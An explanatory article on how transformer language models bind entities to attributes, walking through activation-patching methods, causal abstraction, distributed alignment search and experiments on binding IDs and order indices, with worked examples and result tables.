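# How language models bind entities to their attributes: mechanisms tested by swapping activations

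## The binding problem and how activation swaps test explanations of it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text mentions two or more things of the same kind, a good prediction often depends on which property belongs to which thing. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Joe love?", the model should continue with "jam". If the text instead began "Ann loves jam, Joe loves ale", it would contain the same four items, but the answer would be "ale". The model therefore needs more than a record of which items appeared. It needs binding, a representation of which attribute (ale, jam) goes with which entity (Ann, Joe), in a form that the network can use when a question arrives.

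Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, turned this into a task. A context links n entities to n attributes, and the researchers then ask the model about each entity in turn. Their main version also requires world knowledge. For example, the context places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The network's weights are fixed after training, so they can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which is true in every prompt, but not the fact that Bob lives in Thailand, because the next prompt may put him in France. The weights can at most supply a general procedure for making and reading such links, so the links have to be in the activations, the vectors that the network computes afresh for each prompt.

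*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses a more general version. Each clause of a template holds an entity group, such as (Ann, pie), and a group may have three members instead of two. The question can run in either direction, such as "What does Ann love?" or "Who loves pie?" The direction matters because of how these networks pass information.

### Older forms of the problem

Psychologists have studied binding in vision. Anne Treisman's feature integration theory holds that the visual system analyses colour and shape separately and needs attention to join them into objects. Until attention reaches an object, its features are "unbound" and can change places with those of a neighbour, as Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) explain in *The eye that binds*. When Treisman and Schmidt flashed coloured shapes for a fifth of a second, viewers sometimes reported seeing one shape's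 colour on another.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related difficulty to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Suppose a network represents a thought as a set of active features. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary becomes the same set. Symbolic notation avoids this problem by using variables. In red(x) ∧ triangle(x) ∧ blue(y) ∧ square(y), an example from *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020), the repeated x shows that the red thing is the triangle. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network could at best be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) rejects that conclusion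 but keeps the challenge behind it, which is to explain why people who have one ability also have certain related ones.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a construction. Give every variable a vector v and every value a vector w. To bind a pair, multiply each element of v by each element of w, which yields a grid of products written v ⊗ w. Then add up the grids for all the pairs:

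M = v(Ann) ⊗ w(ale) + v(Joe) ⊗ w(jam)

If the variable vectors are orthogonal and have length one, multiplying M by v(Joe) eliminates the Ann term and returns w(jam) exactly. Each value can therefore be recovered exactly even if every unit in the grid helps store every pair.

So a neural network can bind in principle. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such mechanism built in, and they are trained only to predict well. Any method of binding they use must be learned, and researchers have to find it.

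### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, which a stack of layers revises. This vector is called the token's residual stream. Each layer uses the residual stream to compute an update and adds it back, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

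Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel, computes three vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at token i with the key at each token j and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the values with these weights and writes the result, after one more linear step, into the residual stream at token i. Roughly, the key is a label on a token, the query is a search term, and the value is the content that a successful search brings back. (This query is a vector inside the network. It is a different thing from the question at the end of the prompt.)

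In the models at issue, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can therefore carry information about Tim, but those at "Tim" cannot carry information about tea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the network therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a "Tim" token that carries information about tea. A question that follows the context also cannot change the context's activations, so the question's tokens can only draw on the information already there.

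### A small program that binds, and a swap worked by hand

A person might handle the Ann and Joe prompt with a lookup table. As a program:

1. Store each clause as a variable with a value: Ann = ale, Joe = jam.
2. Find the variable that the question names, and call it Q.
3. Return the value stored under Q.

This program is also a causal model, a set of variables in which a fixed rule computes each one from others. A causal model allows interventions, in which one stops the program partway, sets a variable by hand, and lets the remaining steps run.

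Suppose the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam. What does Ann love?", with the answer ale, and the counterfactual prompt is "Ann loves tea, Joe loves pie. What does Joe love?", with the answer pie. On the counterfactual prompt, the program sets Q to Joe. If we run the program on the original prompt and overwrite Q with Joe after step 2, step 3 looks up Joe in the original table and returns jam, which is the answer to neither prompt. If we instead leave Q alone and overwrite the value stored under Ann with the one from the counterfactual prompt, the program returns tea.

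An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves the activation at one token and layer, such as the last token at a middle layer. The experimenter then runs the original prompt, replaces the activation at that position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the activation carries Q, the answer should change from ale to jam. If the answer stays ale, either the activation does not carry Q or the later layers have another source for it. An answer of pie would suggest that the activation already contains the finished answer, and so that the lookup happened in an earlier layer.

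Much of the literature calls this operation activation patching. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces it along two lines of research, causal abstraction and causal mediation analysis. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis in 2020 to follow gender bias through a transformer's layers, and Feng and Steinhardt use the same term for their own swaps.

### When a program counts as a description of a network

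Causal abstraction makes the comparison exact. Let H be the high-level model (the lookup program) and L the low-level one (the network, with its individual activation values as variables). An alignment assigns to each variable X of H a part Π(X) of the network, along with a rule for translating the network's values into the program's. Write τ for that translation of states and ω for the matching translation of interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define H as a constructive abstraction of L, under the given alignment, when

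τ(state of L under intervention i) = state of H under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. In words: intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and intervening on the program.

That is an all-or-nothing relation, and trained networks seldom satisfy it. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, grades the fit. Write Swap(M, X, s)(b) for the output of model M on original input b, once X has taken the value it has on counterfactual input s. Then

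IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which τ(Swap(L, Π(X), s)(b)) = Swap(H, X, τ(s))(τ(b))

If 83 of 100 swaps produce the answer that the program predicts, IIA is 0.83. When b and s are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and program give the same answer. When the prompts differ, IIA is a stricter test, because the network and program must also agree in states that no normal prompt produces. It is still less strict than the full definition, because it compares only outputs and tries only internal values that some real input produces.

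On the usual reading, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out, an IIA of 100% means that the program exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how good the approximation is. But an intermediate score can also come from a hypothesis that fits some swaps well and others poorly. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" from three true-or-false conditions. At one location, swaps matched the hypothesis "this holds the final answer" with an IIA of about 0.78. The prompts fell into two groups, according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. IIA was high for swaps within a group and low for swaps across groups, so the location did not just hold a noisy copy of the answer. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is o₃, so a location that tracks only o₃ can appear to hold the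 answer.

### Replacing all of an activation, part of it, or an average

Experiments differ in how much they replace, and the results differ in meaning accordingly.

The least selective swap replaces the whole vector. This carries over everything the vector encodes, which at the last token may include the name in the question, its place in the list, and perhaps the answer. A successful swap therefore shows that the vector contained the relevant information, but not how it was encoded. Studies also differ in how many layers they replace. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly replace the last token's residual stream at a single layer. Feng and Steinhardt replace a context token's activations at all layers, and they freeze the rest of the context at its original values so that the change cannot spread through later context tokens. Their swaps therefore test what information a given token's activations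 store, not how the network came to store it there.

A finer option is to replace only a subspace, a few directions within the vector. The difficulty is finding the right ones, because a variable need not line up with individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

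h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we swap p alone, with original input p = 0, q = 1 and counterfactual input p = 1, q = 1. After the swap, the program computes "1 and 1" and returns true. Replacing neuron h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network returns false. By this test the network does not represent p, but the swap failed because of the choice of coordinates. If we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are p and q. Replacing the first and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network returns true.

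Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. With h for the original activation and g for the counterfactual one, the edited activation is

h′ = R⁻¹((I − P)Rh + PRg)

where R is a rotation, I leaves a vector as it is, and P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The formula rotates both vectors, takes k coordinates from the counterfactual and the remainder from the original, and rotates back. Gradient descent then adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the program's prediction as often as possible. Network and program both stay fixed throughout. The experimenter chooses k, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, learns the size of the subspace as well.

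DAS finds structure that neuron-by-neuron search misses. In a network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z), DAS located the two inner equalities with an IIA of 1.00, while alignments confined to whole neurons reached at most 0.73. Two further results from Geiger and colleagues call for care in interpreting what DAS finds. In a language model that they had trained to judge entailment between sentences, they found a subspace with perfect IIA for the variable "this word entails that word". But the subspace split almost completely into two parts, one for each word's identity. It stored the two words rather than the relation between them, a difference that matters for binding. They also ran DAS on an untrained network with random weights, where IIA rose above chance only once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional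 input. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. It also suggests that a flexible enough search can produce some of the effect it reports.

The last option replaces nothing with a saved activation and instead adds an averaged difference vector. Feng and Steinhardt suppose that the activation at an attribute is a sum f(a) + b(k), where f(a) depends on the word and b(k) marks which pair the word belongs to. (The k-th mark is a binding ID, an abstract tag that the attribute shares with its entity.) Take the activation at the second attribute, subtract the activation at the first, and average over many prompts. Since both places draw on the same stock of words, the word parts cancel and the average approaches

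Δ = b(1) − b(0)

If each attribute's activation is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its tag, adding Δ to the first attribute's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the words unchanged. The model should then assign each entity the other's attribute. This test is more demanding than swapping whole vectors because the same Δ has to work for any words.

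### Prompts that tell rival hypotheses apart

Suppose the swap in the Ann and Joe example changes the answer from ale to jam, as the lookup program predicts. Joe is also the second person in both prompts, so a network that ignored names and carried over only the position, "second clause", would answer jam as well. Even a thousand swaps of this kind, with an IIA of 1.00, would not distinguish the two explanations.

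The remedy is to reorder the counterfactual prompt. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the original context is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Tim. The counterfactual context is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the last token's activation from the second run into the first. What the model answers then depends on what the activation contained:

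| Content of the copied activation | Its value in the counterfactual run | Predicted answer in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Order index of the group (positional mechanism) | second | jam |
| Name in the question (lexical mechanism) | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer word (reflexive mechanism) | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant to retrieval | none | tea |

The lexical row describes the lookup program. Across the full set of prompts, the groups that the three mechanisms pick out vary freely over all positions in the list, so a general bias towards one position, such as the final clause, cannot be mistaken for any of the mechanisms.

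Even this design does not show whether the swapped activation holds a pointer or the finished answer. The pointer leads to "pie", which is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt, so either would produce "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to distinguish them.

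## Binding identifiers: tags added to entities and their attributes

The lookup program for the Ann and Joe prompt stores each food directly under a person's name. Feng and Steinhardt propose that a language model instead marks "Ann" and "ale" with one tag and "Joe" and "jam" with another, and answers a question about Joe by finding the food that has Joe's tag. In their proposal, only the matching tags link Joe to jam, and nothing corresponds to Smolensky's products.

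The study appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and much of the later work on binding extends or disputes its proposal. Most of its experiments use LLaMA-30b, a model with roughly 30 billion parameters from Meta's first LLaMA family of open models, released in 2023. A few use the 13-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions.

### Four steps and two binding functions

Number the pairs in a context from zero, so that Ann and ale are pair 0 and Joe and jam are pair 1. The hypothesis has four steps:

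1. For pair k, the model forms a tag k that does not depend on which words fill the pair.
2. The activation at the k-th entity encodes both the entity and tag k.
3. The activation at the k-th attribute encodes both the attribute and tag k.
4. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same tag.

Feng and Steinhardt add a restriction that makes the hypothesis easier to refute: apart from the word and the tag, nothing in these activations affects the answer. If so, a function of two inputs can describe each activation. Γ_E(e, k) gives the activation for entity e with tag k, and Γ_A(a, k) gives the activation for attribute a with tag k. These are the binding functions. An experimenter who overwrites the activation at "Ann" with Γ_E(Ann, 0), saved from any other prompt in which Ann comes first, should see no change in the answers. Suppose the experimenter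 instead arranges the activations as

Γ_E(Ann, 0), Γ_A(ale, 1), Γ_E(Joe, 1), Γ_A(jam, 0)

The model should now pair Ann with jam and Joe with ale, although every word stands where it stood before.

The main task, CAPITALS, uses the prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Names, countries and capitals are each one token long. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Bob lives in the city of", so the next token is the answer. For each evaluation, the researchers sample 100 contexts and ask about every person in them. They found that the token after a name also carries information about that name's binding, so in all experiments "the activation at an entity" covers both tokens.

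### Replacing one item at a time

If each item's activation holds only the item and its tag, an experimenter can swap one item without changing the others. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. Suppose the original context is about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and the counterfactual context is about Carol in Italy and Dan in Peru. The experimenter replaces the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy", which changes the encoded content from "France, tag 0" to "Italy, tag 0". The model should therefore output that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok.

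The model could instead have bound each country to its resident by name, without a tag. "Italy" comes after "Carol" in its prompt, so attention could have written Carol's name into the activation at "Italy". The model would then have matched the copied activation to a question about Carol, and found no country when asked about Alice.

The results of the swaps matched the predictions of the tagging hypothesis. The researchers measured the log probability the model gave each candidate answer (values nearer zero mean higher probability). After they swapped only the first attribute, the model gave the new attribute a high log probability when asked about the first person, and its answer about the second person did not change. After they replaced both the person and the attribute in the first pair, the model answered a question about the new person with the new attribute. When asked about the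 person they had removed, it gave all the candidates roughly equal log probabilities, as it should when no activation in the context represents that person any more.

This is good evidence against bound names in CAPITALS. (In a multiple-choice format, the same researchers found a mechanism that does bind the two items directly.) But the published figures are averages over prompts, so they show which answer gains and which loses, but not how many individual swaps fail.

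The researchers froze the rest of the context, so the test also does not show how the network assigns tags, or whether Bob's tag depends on what the network computed for Alice.

### Moving an activation to another place

A model could also use position instead of tags. When asked about Alice, it might retrieve the first country after her name. Testing this requires changing an activation's apparent position without changing its content, which the position encoding in these models allows.

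LLaMA and Pythia (a family of open research models from EleutherAI) use rotary position encoding. Take a query and a key with two coordinates each. The encoding rotates the query at token m by an angle mθ and the key at token n by nθ. Rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves their dot product alone, so the attention score depends on their contents and on the distance m − n. Real queries and keys consist of many such coordinate pairs, each with its own θ. Write R_m for the full rotation at position m, x_m for the residual stream there, and W_q and W_k for the matrices that produce queries and keys. The score is then

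score(m, n) = (R_m W_q x_m) · (R_n W_k x_n)

Every layer applies the rotation when it computes attention scores, and the network does not add it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore keep x_n and replace R_n with the rotation for another position. Later tokens then attend to the activation as if it were at that position.

Feng and Steinhardt moved the two entity activations past each other, one token at a time, until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two attributes. If position alone encoded the binding, a complete swap would make the model give each person the other's city. The log probabilities hardly changed when the entities moved. They drifted slightly when the attributes moved, with an attribute gaining probability as it moved later in the context, whichever person the question named.

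So the model does not infer the pairs from positions when it answers the question. But the experiment changes only the position at which later tokens attend to an activation. The activation keeps any information it gained when the model first processed the context, which could include the fact that a name came first. A tag that encodes order would therefore pass this test as easily as an arbitrary one.

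### The pull toward later attributes

The researchers interpret the drift as a bias, meaning that it is separate from binding and legitimate to correct for. They give two reasons.

Rotary encoding can, but need not, lower the attention that distant tokens receive. If it does, a model choosing between two countries would favor the later one, which is nearer to the question. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that the usual argument for this effect assumes a query and key that start out aligned. Rotating an aligned pair apart lowers their dot product, but rotation can raise it if the pair starts out misaligned. They prove that for any query and any distance there is a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance, and that for random (Gaussian) queries and keys the expected score is the same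 at every distance. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, they found attention heads that use the rotations to pick out particular positions, such as the previous token.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a mild decay when a model uses only slowly rotating coordinates. But tokens attend only backwards, so the influence of early tokens increases with each layer, which counteracts the decay. Rotary decay may contribute to the drift in LLaMA-30b, but it is a weak explanation until someone measures it there. Feng and Steinhardt leave predicting the size of the drift from the encoding's parameters to future work.

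Their other reason is that the drift, whatever its cause, raises an attribute's log probability no matter whom the question is about, so they can estimate and subtract it. They do this with median-calibrated accuracy, a correction from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which found that GPT-3 is biased toward answers near the end of its prompt. For each attribute position, they subtract the median log probability over all contexts and questions, and count the answer as correct if the right attribute then ranks highest.

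Suppose, for example, that the first city gets a log probability of −1.2 when it is the right answer and −2.0 when it is wrong, while the second city gets −0.5 and −1.0. When asked about Alice, the model wrongly ranks the second city (−1.0) above the first (−1.2). Subtracting the baselines, about −1.6 and −0.75, gives the first city +0.4 and the second −0.25, which corrects the ranking. For a question about Bob, the second city correctly ranks higher both before and after the subtraction.

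Neither this correction nor the alternative, which gives all attributes the same apparent position, uses the correct answers, so if the corrected scores pick out Alice's city, the information must have come from the activations. Calibrated accuracy is therefore sound evidence about where binding information is, but weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. In the invented example, the model's uncorrected answers are right only half the time, yet its calibrated accuracy is 1.00. The score also compares only the attributes in the context, so an intervention that made an unrelated word the most likely continuation would not necessarily lower it.

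### Whether the two properties imply the mechanism

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any model with factorizability and position independence must have the binding ID mechanism. They give the argument for two pairs.

The first step is to construct the binding functions. Γ_E(Ann, 0) is the activation saved at Ann in any context where Ann is the first entity. The choice of context does not matter because, under factorizability, this activation will have the expected effect in every other context.

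Factorizability and position independence together imply that the model always pairs items whose tags match. Substitutions can build a context whose activations are, in order, "Joe, tag 0", "ale, tag 0", "Ann, tag 1" and "jam, tag 1". Because of factorizability, the model answers as it would for "Joe loves ale, Ann loves jam". Because of position independence, the answers stay the same when the two names trade places. The activation for Ann is then next to the one for ale, but the model still pairs Ann with jam, which has the same tag. The same reasoning applies to the other arrangements.

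The deduction follows from the definition of the mechanism, but that definition requires little. "Tag k" means only "whatever an activation has from being in the k-th pair of its context", so either an arbitrary label or the ordinal "first" would satisfy it. The further claim that the word and the tag are separate parts of the vector doesn't follow and needs its own test.

The argument also requires more than the experiments show. It requires both properties to hold exactly, and several substitutions made together to combine the effects that each has alone. The experiments show that the properties hold approximately and on average. They also use two pairs, which leaves only two ways to match people with countries, so a network that merely distinguished "first" from "not first" would produce the same results. With two pairs, every item is at an end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues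 later found retrieval by position to be reliable. They found it to be diffuse in the middle of longer lists.

### Adding and subtracting tags

The more specific version of the hypothesis is the additive one, with a sum for entities as well as for attributes:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

As before, f depends on the word, and the ID vector b depends on the tag. Entities and attributes have separate ID vectors, so each tag k is a pair of vectors, b_E(k) and b_A(k), that the network must somehow treat as matching.

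The earlier tests don't require the activation to be a sum of word and tag. A network could combine the two so that changing tag 0 to tag 1 shifts the activation for France in one direction and the activation for Thailand in another. A single averaged vector would then fail for many words.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference vector for attributes, Δ_A, from 500 samples, and a matching one for entities, Δ_E. They used these vectors to swap the tags of the two attributes, the two entities, or both. They scored every answer against the original context, so a complete swap should reduce accuracy to zero.

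| Vectors used | Question about | No change | Attribute tags exchanged | Entity tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated differences | first entity | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Estimated differences | second entity | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Random, same length | first entity | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random, same length | second entity | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

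These are the strongest results in the study. Accuracy of 0.03 or less means that the model almost always preferred the other person's city. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, the model would have been guessing between two answers, and accuracy would have been near 0.5. The last column is even more important because it shows that accuracy returns to 0.97 or more when the tags are exchanged on both sides, although this makes twice as many changes as exchanging them on one side. That is hard to explain unless the model relies on whether the two tags match.

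The random vectors show that the size of the change does not explain the effect. They are a fairly easy test to pass, though, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is almost perpendicular to any few directions the network uses for binding. They show that the estimated direction is special, but not that it contains only binding information. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) later found, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, that with three entities, another method for identifying the relevant directions exchanged the tags of the second and third more successfully than averaged differences did. They suggest that the averages may include systematic errors unrelated to binding, or that the ID vectors may vary from prompt to prompt.

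Swapping averaged ID vectors also works in networks far smaller than LLaMA-30b. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences with two pairs of arbitrary tokens, and the swap flipped the answer in up to 100% of cases.

With three pairs, the hypothesis predicts that shifting the tags should rotate the pairing in one direction if the entities' tags are shifted and in the other if the attributes' tags are. Suppose every tag moves up by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. If the experimenter shifts the entities' tags, the first entity gets tag 1 and should pair with the second attribute. If the experimenter shifts the attributes' tags instead, the third attribute gets tag 0 and should pair with the first entity. Two pairs cannot test this prediction, because both shifts produce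 the same swap. Feng and Steinhardt ran these shifts on several tasks and models, and the answers moved as predicted in most tasks, more consistently in larger models.

### Distances between tags

Binding tags are vectors, so they can be more or less alike, whereas two variable names in a program are either the same or different. We can therefore ask what happens when two tags are nearly equal, or when a tag is one the model never produced.

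For this experiment the researchers used LLaMA-13b, to save computation. They began with a two-pair context and subtracted Δ_E and Δ_A from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same tag. Accuracy fell to chance. Then they added a new offset to each pair. They built the offsets from two difference vectors that they had measured in three-pair contexts:

h(η, ν) = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

Adding Δ(1) to the first tag gives the second, and adding Δ(2) to the first gives the third. The measured tags therefore have coordinates (η, ν) of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any other values of η and ν give an artificial tag. The researchers held one pair's offset fixed, varied the other's across a grid, and recorded accuracy at each point.

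Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two offsets were close together, so the model could not tell the pairs apart, but it was consistently high when they were far apart. This was also true of artificial tags well outside the triangle formed by the three measured ones, including some with negative coefficients. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the ID vectors lie in a continuous subspace with something like a distance, and that tags work as long as they are far enough apart. They speculate that some attention heads compare tags, since an attention score is a product of two linearly transformed vectors and could serve as a measure of this distance.

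A lookup program keeps two variables separate however similar their names are, but here similarity between tags is enough by itself to destroy the binding. If all usable tags must fit into a limited region, adding pairs will eventually bring some tags close together. The experiment does not show how many pairs this takes, because it tests only two at a time, on one plane through a much larger space.

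### Carrying tags from one kind of prompt to another

If the tags are abstract, ID vectors measured on one kind of text should work on another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on CAPITALS prompts with three pairs. They subtracted the differences for CAPITALS, which removed the binding information, and then added differences measured in another task.

| Source of the ID vectors | Form of the source prompt | Calibrated accuracy | Mean log probability |
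|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 | −1.07 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| SHAPES | The square is green. | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| BIOS | A name followed by a short biography | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| Nothing added back | – | 0.30 | −1.86 |
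| Random directions | – | 0.31 | −2.15 |

Guessing among three answers gives an accuracy of 0.33. In the first row, the procedure restores what it has just removed, so 0.88 is effectively the highest accuracy expected from any source. Relative to that ceiling, vectors from PARALLEL recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, and those from SHAPES recover about 70%. The biography task does poorly. Its attributes are full sentences, so the one-token method does not suit them.

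PARALLEL is the most informative source. In CAPITALS, each person appears in the same sentence as the right country, so a tag could be a sentence number. In PARALLEL, a single sentence lists all the names and then all the countries, yet the ID vectors are still nearly interchangeable with those from CAPITALS. The SHAPES task is to identify which shape has a given colour, so colours are the entities and shapes are the attributes, and the attribute comes first in each sentence.

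The log probabilities are less encouraging than the accuracies. A mean of −1.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.36 for the right answer, and the mean of −1.18 for SHAPES corresponds to about 0.31. The right answer usually ranks first among the three candidates after calibration, but the model does not give it most of the probability. Based on these transfers, Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model may reserve one subspace for binding in all tasks. The table supports this for simple factual templates with CAPITALS as the target.

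### Three terms, and an extra step of reasoning

The researchers wrote prompts in which each statement links a name, a country and a hobby, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming". The question gives two of these terms and asks for the third. One term stays fixed, the question varies another, and the remaining one is the answer, so there are six possible arrangements. In all six, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention. It fell to 0.03 or less when the researchers exchanged tags on one side, and was at least 0.99 when they exchanged them on both.

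These figures are even cleaner than those for CAPITALS, probably because the model only has to copy a word from the context rather than recall a capital. But they support a narrower claim than "three-term binding" suggests. In the tested arrangement, both statements share the fixed term (Italy, in the example), so the model can ignore it and match names with hobbies. The result shows that any of the three kinds of term can serve as entity or attribute, but not that the model can use tags to keep apart four statements in which every name and every country occurs twice.

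The ONEHOP task tests whether the model can use an altered binding in further reasoning. The context again states who lives in which country's capital. The question then adds facts about the residents of four cities, for instance that the person in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model must get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris, and from Paris to tan. Because this is harder, the researchers used LLaMA-65b.

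| Question about | No change | Attribute tags exchanged | Entity tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entity | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Second entity | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

Most of the gap between the accuracy of 0.25 here and the near-zero values for CAPITALS comes from the task. Without any intervention, the model gets about a quarter of the questions wrong. If the score compares only the two people's colours, as Feng and Steinhardt define it for two-pair contexts, even a perfect exchange would cause those mistakes to be scored as correct answers, giving expected accuracies of about 0.27 for the first entity and 0.21 for the second. The observed values are close to these. The exchange therefore seems to work nearly as well as in CAPITALS, and the later steps of reasoning use the altered binding much as they would use an ordinary one.

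### Tags and order of mention coincide

In all of these prompts, the first entity goes with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on. This holds even in PARALLEL, where the word "respectively" makes order the only guide to who lives where. A tag that the network assigns arbitrarily to each pair would therefore give the same answer in every experiment here as a tag that encodes order of mention. Telling them apart requires either prompts that list the attributes in a different order from their entities or a direct look at how the ID vectors change along the list.

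## What the identifiers encode: order of mention, relations and the subspace that holds them

Feng and Steinhardt found that a model's answers hardly change when two names swap apparent positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three retrieval mechanisms, one of which they call positional and find reliable at the ends of a list. These findings concern different kinds of position, so they don't conflict.

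A token's position is its place in the sequence, which attention takes into account when it compares queries with keys. An order index, if the model has one, is part of the activation. It encodes whether an item came first, second or third among items of its kind, regardless of what comes between them. If we put "As the whole village knows," before "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", the position of every token in the original sentence rises by at least five, but Joe is still the second person mentioned.

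Feng and Steinhardt changed only the token positions. If the activation at "Joe" already encoded that Joe was mentioned second, this change would not have removed that information, so their tag could be an order index.

### Moving an activation along the order direction

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the order index directly. Their contexts list seven boxes and the object in each, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and the objects are the attributes.

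The researchers took the activation at the box's name in the final sentence (the second "Z" in this example) from 1,000 prompts and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Although PCA was not given the order of the boxes, the activations in the middle layers of Llama2-7B lined up by order index along the first direction, from the first box at one end to the seventh at the other. In early and late layers, the activations for different boxes overlapped. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia showed a similar pattern. A regression that was given the order predicted it about as well as the first PCA direction did, so PCA had missed little of the information about order.

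To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the activation x of the first box in the question:

x′ = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B reads off the coordinates of x in the PCA subspace, Bᵀ turns coordinates back into a full activation vector, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. For Llama2-7B they made the edit at layer 8, with v = 2.5 and α = 3. In one prompt the question was about Box Z, which held the coffee, and the answers changed as follows:

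| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The question still named Box Z, and the context had not changed. If tags were arbitrary labels, we would not expect one fixed direction to lead through the boxes in list order. This is good evidence that the tag is ordinal, at least at the question's end of the lookup.

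The third answer in the table is wrong, and other examples contain similar repeats and skips. Dai and colleagues explain that each order index occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over one. They also chose the step size rather than measuring the distance between neighbouring boxes, and their formula enlarges the existing component along the direction as well as shifting it.

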